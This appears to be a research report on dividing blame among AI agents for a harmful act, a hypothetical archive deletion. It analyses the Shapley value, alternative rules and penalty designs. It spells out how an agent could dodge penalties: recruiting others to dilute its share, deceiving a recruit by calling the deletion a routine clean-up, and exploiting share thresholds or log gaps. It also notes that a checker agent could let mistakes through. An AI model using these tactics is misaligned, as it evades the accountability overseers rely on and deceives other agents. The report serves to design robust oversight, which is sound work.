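A starts with the same share in the second and third rows and recruits a substitute in both, but its share falls twice as far in the third. In that row, A is pivotal only if it joins after B and before C, and when A joins after B, C has probably joined already. The proportional saving grows with the number of agents the plan needs. If $n$ agents are all needed and A recruits a substitute for itself, its share falls from $1/n$ to $1/(n(n+1))$.

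The weights add up to one half, because B joins before A in half of all orders. If the total is 1 and extra participants never reduce the harm, the bracket can't be lower than −1. One recruit added to an unchanged plan can therefore save A at most one half. If A's share falls by more than that, as when it falls to zero because A persuades B and then stands back, the plan has changed too.

Whether a plan counts as unchanged depends on how the designer measures harm. If B adds a second command that is enough to delete the archive, A can still delete it alone, so the old value $v(\{A\}) = 1$ stays the same under the baseline used here. Under Friedenberg and Halpern's baseline, which measures what a group could have prevented, the value falls to 0 because A can no longer save the archive by holding back. With a split password, A can no longer cause the loss alone but can still prevent it, so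 the value falls to 0 under the first baseline and stays at 1 under the second. The formula works only in the game whose old values have stayed the same, though the final shares are the same in both games because the Shapley value is self-dual.

Splitting a password between A and B lowers A's share from 1 to one half in two steps. The split itself is a redesign, and it takes A's share from 1 to 0 because A can't delete anything with half a password. Recruiting B, who holds the other half, then raises A's share from 0 to one half. This matches the formula, which predicts that recruiting a complement raises the recruiter's share.

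Machine-learning researchers use a similar quantity. *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (2022) defines the interaction between two players as the Shapley value they would get if treated as one player, minus the values each would get in the other's absence. This equals a sum of the same brackets with the weight $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!/n!$. It can't replace the recruiting formula, because the interaction is −½ in both the second and third rows of the table, although A saves 1/6 in one and 1/3 in the other. To get the recruiter's saving, each term has to be multiplied by $(|S|+1)/(n+1)$ before summing.

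### Balanced contributions

Swapping A and B changes neither the bracket nor the weights, so B's presence changes A's share by exactly as much as A's presence changes B's share. The economist Roger Myerson called this property *balanced contributions* in *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules* (1980), and his proof uses the same kind of bracket. In his model, players meet in conferences to plan joint action, and one player's contribution to another is what the second would lose if the first withdrew from every conference. Exactly one efficient rule has balanced contributions, and it is the Shapley value when payoffs can pass freely between players. *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities* (Casajus, Funaki and Huettner, 2025) describes the property as a statement about fairness, unlike the more technical additivity axiom.

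With two agents the proof takes two lines. If each of them would bear 1 when acting without the other, balanced contributions requires

$$\varphi_A - 1 = \varphi_B - 1$$

and efficiency requires $\varphi_A + \varphi_B = 1$, so both shares are one half.

This is less clearly fair when A recruited B. In Myerson's setting, both players contribute something and can threaten to leave, so it makes sense that neither should be able to hurt the other more than itself. In the archive case, the equation compares B's half of the blame with the full blame B would bear for deleting the archive alone, so B appears to benefit. But B would never have deleted it alone. B's share was 0 before A's approach, and recruitment raised it to one half.

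No efficient rule can stop A from saving by recruiting B and still satisfy balanced contributions. If A keeps its full share of 1 after B joins, B's share must be 0. A's presence then lowers B's share from 1 to 0, while B's presence doesn't change A's share, so the rule treats recruiter and recruit differently.

Casajus and colleagues also consider a complication that the archive example has left out so far, which is that what a group can achieve can depend on how the outsiders are grouped. Suppose A deletes the archive, and B and C are administrators who can restore it from a backup only by working together. If A acts alone, the loss is lasting when B and C work separately, but there is none when they cooperate. The solution the paper studies averages over the possible groupings of outsiders, which here have a probability of one half each, so $v(\{A\}) = ½$. Now A persuades both administrators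 to stand down. Because the restoration needs both of them, A together with just one of them has the value 1, and the shares are 5/6 for A and 1/12 each for B and C. If we assume instead that outsiders always do their best to prevent the harm, B and C would cooperate, $v(\{A\})$ would be 0, and A's share would be 2/3. A's share therefore depends on how likely B and C would have been to cooperate if A had not recruited them.

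### Contracts between agents already in the game

The economist Ilya Segal (2000) studies a related problem in a working-paper version of *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*. In random-order bargaining, each player receives what it adds when it joins, and the Shapley value is the case in which all orders are equally likely. Under an *inclusive* contract between two players, $i$ and $j$, $j$'s contribution arrives with $i$ unless it has already arrived. Such a contract is profitable if $j$ is a substitute for the other players once $i$ is present.

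This condition is easy to confuse with the one for recruiting, where B has to be a substitute for A itself. If A holds the key and either B or C can send the command, A's share of the blame is 2/3 and B's is 1/6, for a total of 5/6. Under an inclusive contract, A's arrival brings B along, so the two also account for the loss in the order A, C, B, where C used to be pivotal. Their joint share rises to 1. The extra 1/6 would be a profit if they were dividing gains, but they are dividing blame, so A and B would rather B stayed independent. A response rule assumes that recruits act whenever their recruiter does, which is much the same assumption the inclusive contract makes about B.

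Segal treats collusion, in which one player takes over the other's resources entirely, as a combination of inclusion and exclusion. The published version of the paper, Segal (2003), shows that collusion is profitable when other players reduce the complementarity of the colluding pair, and unprofitable when they increase it. For example, if agents A, B and C can each delete the archive alone, the bracket for A and B is −1 without C and 0 with C, so C increases their complementarity. Merging A and B into one player therefore lowers their joint share of the blame, from 2/3 to 1/2. A designer who treats B as a mere tool of A could reduce the pair's combined blame in the same way, if C still counts separately.

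There seems to be no paper directly about recruiting outsiders to dilute one's own share of blame. A search found only related work such as *Coalitional Manipulations*, which, like Segal's contracts, concerns players who are in the game from the start. The recruiting formula is Myerson's balanced contributions property, stated from one player's side, but there is no published analysis against which to check its use here as a measure of the incentive to recruit.

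### When a recruit raises the recruiter's share

Recruiting can also backfire. Suppose C has sent a command that is enough to delete the archive. A has half of a password, which is useless without the other half, so A is a dummy and its share is 0. Then A recruits B, who has the other half. C's command is still enough by itself, but now A and B can also delete the archive together. A is pivotal in one of the six orders (B, A, C), B is pivotal in one (A, B, C), and C is pivotal in the other four. A's share has risen from 0 to 1/6, although the harm is no greater (see the last row of the formula's table).

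This plan is the dual of the earlier one with the key, once B and C swap names. The earlier plan needed one particular agent together with either of the others, while this one needs either one particular agent alone or the other two together. A bears 1/6 in both, down from 1 in one case and up from 0 in the other.

Political scientists found the same effect in voting. Suppose C has two votes, A has one, and a motion needs two votes to pass. C decides every motion alone, so A has no power. If B joins with one vote and the threshold stays at two, A's fraction of the votes falls from a third to a quarter, but its Shapley–Shubik index rises from 0 to 1/6. Brams and Affuso (1976), in *Power and size*, called this the *paradox of new members* and showed that it had occurred when new states joined the US Electoral College and when new countries joined the European Community's Council of Ministers.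 Luxembourg gained voting power when Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined the Council, although its fraction of the votes fell.

A voter would welcome such a gain, but it raises A's penalty. C benefits instead, because its share falls from 1 to 2/3 even though it recruited nobody. An agent that has already done enough to cause a harm therefore has a reason to encourage others to form their own plan.

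## Comparing the Shapley value with other rules for sharing blame

Baier and colleagues note that there are several ways to measure a player's value in a cooperative game, and that they chose the Shapley value for "its familiarity and its canonicity". No rule that keeps efficiency, symmetry and the dummy property removes A's gain from recruiting B. Several rules that give up efficiency increase the gain. A few others prevent it, but they also no longer divide a fixed total.

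### Blame that falls when an agent acts worse

Triantafyllou and colleagues study a blame game that measures preventable harm in teams of agents that share one reward. The blame to be divided is the difference between the team's best possible expected reward and the expected reward from its actual behaviour. For any group $S$, $\Delta_S$ is how much the group could have raised the reward by changing its own behaviour while everyone else's stayed the same.

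They also propose a property called *performance monotonicity*. It requires that an agent's blame not rise if the agent switches to behaviour that gives the team the same or a higher reward and nobody else changes. Without this property, a rule can penalize an agent for doing better. They prove that no rule can have this property together with efficiency, symmetry and the dummy property.

The proof needs only two agents, each of which chooses action 0, 1 or 2 once. The team's rewards are:

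| | Agent 2 takes 0 | Agent 2 takes 1 | Agent 2 takes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 takes 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 takes 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

Agent 2 takes action 0 throughout. If agent 1 takes action 0 too, the team gets nothing, and either agent could have raised the reward to 2 by switching to action 2. The total blame is 2, and each agent bears 1 because the two are interchangeable.

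If agent 1 takes action 1 instead, the team gets 0.9. Every reward in that row is 0.9, so agent 2 can't change the result. Agent 2 is therefore a dummy and bears no blame. Agent 1 could still have raised the reward to 2, so it bears the whole gap of 1.1. Its blame has risen from 1 to 1.1 even though it acted better.

The Shapley value satisfies the similar-sounding property of strong monotonicity, but that property has no bearing here. Strong monotonicity compares what an agent adds to each group. When agent 1 takes action 0, it adds 2 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second. When it takes action 1, it adds 1.1 in either position. Neither action adds at least as much in both positions, so strong monotonicity doesn't rank them.

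The example creates only a mild incentive. Suppose agent 1 receives the team's reward and is penalized by λ times its own blame. It then prefers action 0 to action 1 only if λ is above 9, and it prefers action 2 to both because action 2 brings a reward of 2 and no blame (own calculation). The perverse ranking matters only to an agent with a private reason to avoid action 2, which A has if it wants the archive gone.

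### From acting worse to recruiting

Agent 1 lowers its blame the same way a recruiter does, by turning a dummy into a contributor. But the total blame rises from 1.1 to 2 in the example, whereas it stays at 1 when A recruits B. Another difference is that agent 2 takes the same action in both cases, whereas B seems to do something new.

A small change to the example removes both differences. If the reward is any $r$ below 1 instead of 0.9, agent 1 bears $2 - r$ if it takes action 1 and still bears 1 if it takes action 0, so the contradiction remains. At $r = 0$, the total is 2 in both cases, and agent 1 halves its blame by choosing action 0.

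This example is the archive with a split password (own construction). A has three possible actions. In action 0, A splits the password and asks B to enter one half. In action 1, A deletes the archive without B's help, and in action 2, A does not touch the archive. B's fixed behaviour is to do what A asks, and its alternative is to refuse. B's refusal saves the archive only if A has split the password.

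A's share therefore falls from all of the blame to half, even though the game starts before A approaches B. When B sent a duplicate command, starting the game that early kept all of the blame on A, because B's refusal would not have prevented the deletion. With a split password, B can prevent the deletion by refusing, so B is a contributor. Starting the game earlier doesn't protect against every plan, and neither does replacing the Shapley value with another rule that has the same three properties.

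Performance monotonicity would protect against this plan. If the game starts before the approach and B's response is already settled, recruiting B changes only A's behaviour. The archive is lost either way, so A's blame must stay the same (this report's own argument from the definition). To get this protection, the designer has to give up efficiency, symmetry or the dummy property.

### Four alternatives to the Shapley value

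Triantafyllou and colleagues compare the Shapley value with four other rules:

- *Marginal contribution* gives agent $i$ blame of $\Delta_i$, the amount it could have improved matters by itself. This is counterfactual impact under another name. It satisfies performance monotonicity.
- The *Banzhaf index*, which the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s to measure voting power, averages what an agent adds to each group, as the Shapley value does. But it gives all $2^{n-1}$ groups without the agent the same weight.
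- *Max-efficient rationality* assigns as much blame as it can without giving any group more than that group could have prevented.
- *Average participation* is their own proposal. It takes each group in turn, divides $\Delta_S$ equally among the contributors in the group, and averages the results over all non-empty groups.

For a contributor $i$, average participation gives

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^n - 1} \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{\Delta_S}{\text{number of contributors in } S}$$

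and a dummy gets zero. The rule satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which compares two ways of behaving only if the same agents are contributors under both. Recruiting turns a dummy into a contributor, so the weaker property doesn't apply to it.

### Testing the rules in simulation

One of their experiments tests performance monotonicity on an 8-by-8 grid, where two agents steer a single actor towards a goal worth 1. Ordinary cells carry a penalty of 0.01 or 0.02, and hazards carry a penalty of 0.5. Agent 1 picks the moves but sometimes misjudges the penalties. Agent 2 can override agent 1 with the best move, for a penalty of 0.05 each time. To decide when to step in, agent 2 uses a model of how reliable agent 1 is, and the experimenters varied how accurate that model was.

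Agent 2 performs best when its model is right, so a rule that satisfies performance monotonicity should assign it the least blame in that case. Marginal contribution and average participation did so, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which always agree when there are two agents, did not.

The Shapley formula explains why (own derivation). Agent 2's share is the average of two amounts. The first is what it could have gained by responding better to the partner it actually had. The second is the loss that would remain if agent 1 had played perfectly and agent 2 had behaved as it did. A perfect partner needs no correcting, so the second amount comes entirely from agent 2's overrides, and agent 2 can reduce it by stepping in less often than it should. If a designer had one AI agent check another's work and penalized the checker's Shapley share, the checker would have an incentive to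 let some mistakes through.

The other experiment varies how many agents must cooperate to improve the result. Four agents, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, move through a graph, choosing the upper or the lower level at each step. The team scores +1 if the agents choosing the lower level have a combined weight of at least 1, 7, 9 or 10, depending on the version, and −1 otherwise. All four always choose the upper level, so the team scores −1. The smallest group that could have improved the result has one, two, three or four members, respectively.

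The table shows the total blame that each rule assigns, as a fraction of the team's loss. I calculated the values from the published weights and thresholds, and they agree with the pattern that Triantafyllou and colleagues describe.

| Rule | One agent needed | Two needed | Three needed | Four needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
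| Marginal contribution | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average participation | 1 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Marginal contribution assigns four times the loss in total when any one agent could have prevented it, and nothing when prevention takes two or more. The last column matches the archive case in which A and three recruits each send a command that is enough alone, because only all four together could have saved the archive. Average participation would then assign about 7 per cent of the blame in total, divided among the four.

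### The archive under each rule

With two agents, the rules need only three numbers. If A deletes the archive alone, $\Delta_A$ is 1. As in the earlier games of preventable harm, the either-suffices plan has $\Delta_A = \Delta_B = 0$ and $\Delta_{AB} = 1$, while all three values are 1 if A and B split the password. These games start after B has agreed. A's blame is then as follows (own calculations):

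| Rule | A alone | Either-suffices plan | All-needed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf index | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average participation | 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 1 | 0 | anything from 0 to 1 |

The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index both average $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_{AB} - \Delta_B$. These terms are 0 and 1 in the either-suffices plan (two commands) and 1 and 0 in the all-needed plan (a split password), so A's blame is 1/2 in both. Marginal contribution is $\Delta_A$ alone, which is 0 in the either-suffices plan and 1 in the all-needed plan. Average participation is one third of $\Delta_A + \Delta_{AB}/2$, which is 1/6 in the either-suffices plan and 1/2 in the all-needed plan. Max-efficient rationality caps each agent's blame at what it could have prevented alone, which is nothing in the either-suffices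 plan. In the all-needed plan, it caps the pair's combined blame at 1 but doesn't determine how to divide it, so the designer needs a tie-breaking rule.

In the either-suffices plan, dilution is worse under the rules that give up efficiency. One recruit halves A's blame under the Shapley value, but removes five sixths of it under average participation and all of it under marginal contribution. With three recruits who each send their own command, A's blame is 1/4 under the Shapley value, 1/8 under the Banzhaf index, 1/60 under average participation and zero under the other two rules.

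Average participation also has a loophole that the Shapley value lacks, because listing idle bystanders reduces A's blame. A's blame is 1 when A is the only agent listed. If the investigator also lists an idle B, there are three non-empty groups instead of one, and A's blame falls to 2/3. Adding more bystanders lowers it towards 1/2. The bystanders bear nothing, as the dummy property requires, but the rule lacks efficiency, so the blame that A loses needn't go to anyone.

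Marginal contribution looks better in the last column because A's blame stays at 1, but B also bears 1, so the rule assigns twice the harm that occurred. A also would not choose the split password if two separate commands brought its blame down to zero. Marginal contribution allows this even though it satisfies performance monotonicity, because that condition holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, and B's behaviour has changed in a game that starts after A approaches B.

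Starting the game earlier helps here. If B would have done nothing unasked, A could have saved the archive under either plan by leaving both the archive and B alone, so A's marginal contribution is 1 in both (own calculation). With an early start, this is the only rule in the table that keeps A's blame from falling under either plan, but it still depends on knowing what B would have done unasked.

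### When the evidence is incomplete

Triantafyllou and colleagues also consider investigators who don't know exactly how the agents behaved. They propose that uncertainty should never increase an agent's blame, and call this *Blackstone consistency*, after the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A rule can achieve this by giving each agent the lowest Shapley share compatible with the evidence.

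This helps a recruiter. Suppose the log contains A's delete command but has a gap where B's would be. A's share is 1 if B did nothing and 1/2 if B joined in, so A gets the lower figure, 1/2. B's share is 0 or 1/2, so B gets 0, and half the blame is assigned to no one (own calculation). A would benefit even if B did nothing, as long as B was suspected of joining in.

In the graph experiments, the total blame under the cautious method fell as uncertainty grew. Using a best estimate of the agents' behaviour instead typically assigned some agent too much blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues accept that assigning too little blame can encourage bad behaviour, and they don't claim to have settled the trade-off. The cautious method also took about 92 seconds per calculation on a laptop, compared with 2 for the ordinary Shapley value.

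### Newer proposals for AI agents

Later work on AI agents mostly chooses between the Shapley value and related rules. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the collective behaviour of agents, warns that measuring each agent's effect separately can be unfair when agents interact strongly, and proposes the Shapley value as a remedy. In the case of two delete commands, using the Shapley value raises A's blame only from 0 to 1/2.

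*Agents that Matter* (2026) compares the Shapley value with leave-one-out attribution, which works like marginal contribution, and with two extensions of the Shapley value. The Owen value accounts for groups the designer specifies in advance, and the Myerson value accounts for who can communicate with whom. Both use information that might identify a recruiter, but neither necessarily raises the recruiter's share of the blame.

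If A, B and C can each delete the archive alone, grouping A with its recruit B lowers their joint share, just as merging them did. The Owen value gives A 1/4, instead of the 1/3 it gets under the Shapley value (own calculation).

The Myerson value can do even worse, assigning no blame to the agent that connected all the others. Suppose B and C can communicate only through A. The Myerson value gives an unconnected group the sum of its parts' values, so the loss counts twice for B and C without A. When A joins them, the three are connected and the loss counts once, so A adds −1. This cancels the 1 that A adds when it joins first, so A's share is zero (own calculation).

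*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats each action at each moment as a player and divides the total risk among the actions. An agent's blame could then be the sum over its actions. But if A sends one delete command and asks B to send nine, and any one of the ten would be enough to cause the harm, A bears only 1/10 of the blame (own calculation). A can therefore reduce its share by recruiting one agent that acts many times instead of recruiting many agents.

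*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) repeats the objection that, under the Shapley value, agents who contribute more to a task may end up with more of the blame. That seems unfair to a diligent team member. It could also let a recruiter reduce its own share of the blame by leaving most of the work to others.

### Scoring decisions instead of dividing blame

A designer could also stop dividing blame. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (Hiller, Israel and Heitzig, 2021) scores each decision by how far it raised the probability of a bad outcome, then combines the scores of all an agent's or group's decisions. There is no fixed total, so A's score doesn't fall just because B has one too.

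Their *risk-taking* measure considers every way the other agents and the environment might behave. For each scenario, it compares the lowest risk the agent could have achieved before its decision with the lowest it could achieve afterwards. The score is the largest increase. If A sends a delete command without knowing what B will do, one scenario is that B stays idle, in which case the risk rises from 0 to 1. A's score is therefore 1 whether or not B also sends a command (own calculation).

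The measure also works for a split password. In one of Hiller and colleagues' examples, two agents can each run a costly test on a component. The second doesn't know what the first did, and a fault goes unnoticed only if both skip the test. Each gets a score of 1 for skipping it. Hiller and colleagues leave out any estimate of how likely the other agents are to act because they don't want such estimates used as excuses, so a recruiter could not plead that B would probably refuse.

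A might instead wait until B has deleted the archive and then send a redundant command. That command scores 0, but A's earlier request to B scores 1, because in the scenario where B complies, A has given up its chance to keep the archive safe. To combine scores $r_1, \dots, r_m$, Hiller and colleagues favour

$$1 - (1 - r_1)(1 - r_2)\cdots(1 - r_m)$$

An operator who twice ignores a warning, each time with a 90 per cent chance of disaster, gets a combined score of 0.99. If any decision scores 1, the combined score is 1 regardless of the others, so A's redundant command can't lower the score from its request.

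The choice of measure matters, though. Another of their measures counts only increases in the minimum risk, meaning the risk that remains whatever others do. If A enters its half of the password first, A scores 0 because B can still refuse to enter the other half.

These measures have a cost of their own, which Hiller and colleagues prove with three requirements:

- An action gets the same score in any situations the agent can't tell apart.
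- An action scores 0 if it is certain to avoid the harm and every alternative is certain to cause it.
- An action scores 1 if it is certain to cause the harm and every alternative is certain to avoid it.

No measure satisfies all three. Two autonomous vehicles are heading towards each other and will crash unless both move to their own left or both to their own right. The second vehicle chooses without knowing what the first has done. Going left must score 0 if the first vehicle went left, because it is certain to avoid the crash, and 1 if the first went right, because it is certain to cause it. But the second vehicle can't tell these situations apart, so the two scores must also be equal.

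The risk-taking measure gives each vehicle a score of 1 whichever way it turns, so neither can avoid responsibility. A *negligence* measure subtracts the risk that the agent could not have avoided, so both vehicles score 0, even if they crash. Hiller and colleagues show that the same choice arises for whole outcomes. If scores depend only on what agents can tell apart, no measure can both give everyone a sure way to avoid responsibility and guarantee that someone is responsible for every avoidable harm.

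The negligence measure looks like the better choice for penalizing recruiters. A always has the safe option of leaving the archive and the other agents alone, so nothing is subtracted from its score, which stays at 1. Suppose A rigs the archive so that it survives only if B and C, who can't communicate, choose matching settings. If they fail to match, B and C score 0, which seems fair to them, while A scores 1 for rigging it (own calculation). But everyone who knowingly takes part in an ordinary deletion also scores 1, including a recruit who only did what A asked. The penalties then add up to more than the harm, and they don't distinguish the agent who started the plan from those who joined it.

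## Working out when recruiting pays

A smaller share is worth having only if other agents agree to join and cost A less than they save it. Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 12 per unit of blame, so A pays 12 for deleting the archive alone. Finding and persuading a recruit costs A 1. The harm stays at 1, the agents share the blame equally, and the designer always finds out who took part. With $n$ agents, including A, the plan costs A

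$$\frac{12}{n} + (n-1)$$

This comes to 12 if A acts alone, 7 with one recruit, 6 with two or three, and 6.4 with four. The total then rises slowly, returning to 12 at eleven recruits. If losing the archive is worth 8 to A, the penalty deters A from acting alone but not from acting with B. All totals for the archive in this section are this report's own calculations.

Quadrupling the penalty to 48 per unit of blame only roughly doubles A's lowest cost, to about 12.9, because A's best plan then has seven agents sharing the blame. In general, A's lowest cost is close to $2\sqrt{\lambda c} - c$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty rate and $c$ is the cost per recruit. Making recruits more expensive prevents recruitment more effectively than raising the penalty. At the original penalty, the first recruit saves A 6 and later ones save less, so A gains nothing from a recruit who costs more than 6.

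### Recruits who demand compensation

So far the recruits have taken on blame for nothing. Now suppose they know what they are joining, face the same penalty of 12 per unit, and refuse unless A makes up for it. Each recruit asks for $12/n$, and A still spends 1 on finding and persuading it:

$$\frac{12}{n} + (n-1)\left(\frac{12}{n} + 1\right) = 12 + (n-1)$$

A now never gains by recruiting. B takes 6 of A's penalty but charges A 6, and A has also spent 1 on finding B. This holds however the agents divide the blame, because their shares always add up to 1, so their penalties add up to 12 and A ends up covering all 12.

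Economists make the same argument about firms and their employees. In *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, Polinsky and Shavell (1993) consider an employee who may cause an accident that does $500,000 of harm. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 and lowers the probability of an accident from 4 to 1 per cent. After an accident, the firm can at most withhold the employee's wages of about $32,000, which is too little to justify the cost of care. Adding a state fine of $100,000 makes care worthwhile. But the employee then wants another $1,000 in expected pay to cover the 1 per cent chance of the fine, so the firm pays the fine indirectly. Polinsky and Shavell therefore recommend lowering the firm's own liability to $400,000, so that the two penalties add up to the harm.

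Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), in *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement*, put this more generally. If a fine equals the environmental damage, a regulator can split it between firm and worker in any proportion without changing what either does, because wages adjust to cancel the split. For this to hold, they say, the firm must be able to observe the worker's care, pay must respond to both that care and the firm's decisions, and both must be able to afford their fines.

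Fining both parties for the full damage is excessive if the pay between them can adjust, but necessary if pay is fixed, because then neither can pass any of the damage on to the other. AI agents that carry out each other's requests without bargaining are closer to the fixed-pay case, where a divided penalty is too weak.

A share of the proceeds can also serve as compensation. The legal scholar Guttel gives the example of two people who steal $100,000 together. If two years in prison is the right penalty for stealing that amount and one year is right for $50,000, then one year each should deter them, since each expects to get only half. Criminal law nonetheless gives each the full two years, which Guttel considers excessive. Halving the penalty should still deter here because the partner also takes half the money. A recruiter that keeps the whole benefit of the deletion but passes on half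 the penalty gives up nothing in return.

### Recruits who accept too little

Under a linear penalty, then, A gains only if recruits accept less than the penalty they take on. Let $\mu$ be what a unit of blame costs a recruit in its own estimation. With equal shares, A's cost is

$$\mu + \frac{12-\mu}{n} + (n-1)$$

Recruiting dilutes only the difference between 12 and $\mu$. If recruits mind blame half as much as A does, A's cost falls from 12 to 10 with either one or two recruits. Once $\mu$ reaches 10, even one recruit doesn't lower A's cost.

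The gap can arise because A deceives B, for example by describing the deletion as a routine clean-up. B then asks for nothing, and A pays 7 instead of 13. The lie saves A 6, which equals the penalty B bears. The gap can also arise without a lie. Kraakman (1998) notes in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* that employers may know more than their employees about the risk of an accident, and employees who underestimate a risk will ask for too little to bear it.

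B may also understand the plan but give little or no weight to blame. Mu and Najib's utility function rules this out by using the same weight $\lambda$ for every agent. In practice, another developer may have built B with a much smaller penalty for blame, or none.

It may also be impossible to make B pay. Kraakman, drawing on earlier work by Kornhauser and Sykes, argues that how the law divides liability between an employer and an employee matters little if both can pay and can bargain easily, because they can divide it again by contract. But if only the employee is liable and has little money, the employer bears at most a small rise in wages to cover the employee's limited risk. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a firm with no liability of its own would pay $1,000 in extra wages for an expected harm of $5,000 (own calculation). An AI agent that its operator is about to retire may have even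 less to lose than an employee without savings.

Some recruits also accept the penalty knowingly because they want the archive gone. Suppose the deletion is worth 8 to A and 7 to B. Neither would do it alone, because the penalty is 12. Together they bear 6 each, and A spends 1 on recruiting, so each gains 1 overall. The pair still bears the full penalty. If 12 accurately measures the harm, an economist might say that the deletion benefited them more than it harmed everyone else. A designer who wants the archive kept regardless has set the penalty too low to deter two agents who both want it gone.

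### Penalties that are not proportional to the share

To go easy on minor contributors, a designer could square the share, so that an agent with a share $\varphi$ receives a penalty of $12\varphi^2$. An agent acting alone still receives a penalty of 12, but $n$ equal participants receive $12/n^2$ each, or $12/n$ in total. Because the total penalty falls as the group grows, A can compensate every recruit in full and still be better off than acting alone.

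Another lenient option is to ignore small shares. Suppose an agent pays 12 per unit of blame if its share is above 0.3 and nothing otherwise. Four equal participants have 0.25 each, so none of them pays a penalty. The table gives A's total cost under the three penalties, including 1 for each recruit.

| Agents, including A | Linear, no compensation | Linear, full compensation | Squared, no compensation | Squared, full compensation | Threshold of 0.3, no compensation | Threshold of 0.3, full compensation |
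|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 13 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 | 3.3 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 | 3.8 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 16 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 4 | 4 |

A's total loss is the same whether it fully compensates its recruits under the squared penalty or leaves them uncompensated under the linear one, so squaring removes all the protection that informed recruits would have provided.

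The threshold looks safe when A has one or two informed recruits but fails completely with three, so a designer who tested only pairs would miss the failure. A lower threshold requires more recruits. Below 1/13, A would need at least thirteen to get everyone under it, and compensating them would cost more than the original penalty. A threshold this low protects only against recruits who are compensated. A rule can also have an unintended threshold, for instance if investigators don't pursue agents with small shares because it isn't worth their time.

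Whether recruiting pays depends on how the agents experience the penalty, which can differ from the formula. Segerson and Tietenberg assume that firm and worker are both neutral about risk. But an agent that minds a loss of 12 more than twice as much as a loss of 6 will treat a linear penalty rather like a squared one, and two such agents may both gain from splitting the penalty.

A penalty that rises less than proportionally with blame discourages splitting. Suppose every contributor pays a fixed 4 plus 8 per unit of blame. Acting alone still costs 12, but four equal participants now pay 24 in total. Segerson and Tietenberg leave such fixed amounts aside because they don't affect how careful anyone is, although they acknowledge that a fixed fine could affect whether a firm operates at all. The fixed amount matters here because agents are likewise deciding whether to take part in a plan.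 But A can still reduce its own cost to about 8.7 by recruiting others without compensating them. The fixed amount is also harsh on agents that contributed very little. And it gives the four a reason to make one of them look solely responsible, since that agent would pay only 12 and the others could reimburse it.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

A can do better than an equal split if it doesn't compensate the recruits. In the plan where B holds the key and either A or C can send the command, A's share is 1/6, so its cost under the linear penalty is 4 instead of 6. If A fully compensates both recruits, its cost is 14 whether the shares are equal or not. Under the squared penalty, a recruiter that pays full compensation does worse with unequal shares. A's cost rises from 6 to 8 because B's share of 2/3 carries a large penalty that A has to cover.

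The compensation argument needs both efficiency and a total blame that stays the same from plan to plan. With a linear penalty and full compensation, A in effect pays 12 times the total blame plus the cost of the recruits. A recruit that makes the damage worse raises what A pays if the rule counts the extra damage, while one that lowers the total blame reduces A's penalties and compensation, even if the archive is just as badly damaged. In the earlier example, three recruits lowered the total to 0.4 under the cost discount proposed by Friedenberg and Halpern, so A would pay 4.8 in penalties and compensation and 3 for recruiting, or 7.8 in all. Average participation gives A and one recruit a total of only 1/3 when each sends its own command, so A would pay 5, including the cost of the recruit.

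*Certain detection.* If the designer discovers only some deletions, the usual correction is to divide the penalty by the probability of discovery, as both Polinsky and Shavell and Segerson and Tietenberg advise. But recruits can themselves raise that probability, because each of them might talk or leave a trace. Suppose each participant independently has a probability $q$ of giving the whole plan away, and the designer has set the penalty at $12/q$ per unit of blame so that a lone agent expects to pay 12. With equal shares and no compensation, A's expected cost is

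$$\frac{12}{q}\cdot\frac{1-(1-q)^n}{n} + (n-1)$$

If $q$ is 0.5, one recruit lowers A's cost to 10 and three lower it to about 8.6, so recruiting still benefits A. If $q$ is 0.1, one recruit raises A's cost to 12.4. When detection is unlikely, adding a second participant nearly doubles the risk of detection, which cancels almost all of the benefit of halving A's share. The gain from uncompensated recruits is therefore greatest when a lone agent would probably be discovered anyway.

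A designer can make recruits riskier still. In *Conspiracy Theory*, Katyal (2003) argues that the possibility of defection forces a criminal group to spend money on monitoring its members and weakens their trust in one another. Angelucci and Han find that an authority can increase deterrence without more frequent audits by promising employees who report their own misconduct a lower sanction than they could expect if they kept quiet. In the archive example, the designer would reduce B's share of the blame if B reported the plan. To keep the total fixed, the designer would have to add the same amount to someone else's share, most obviously A's.

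Someone who discovers a loss may still not know who caused it. Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, model a team whose project succeeds only if at least two members contribute. The manager sees only the result and is unwilling to blame anyone who might not really have been responsible. At most one member can be really responsible for a failure, but if the whole team is formally responsible, the manager can't tell who it is and so blames nobody. The members know this and don't contribute. The Shapley value would instead divide the blame among them.

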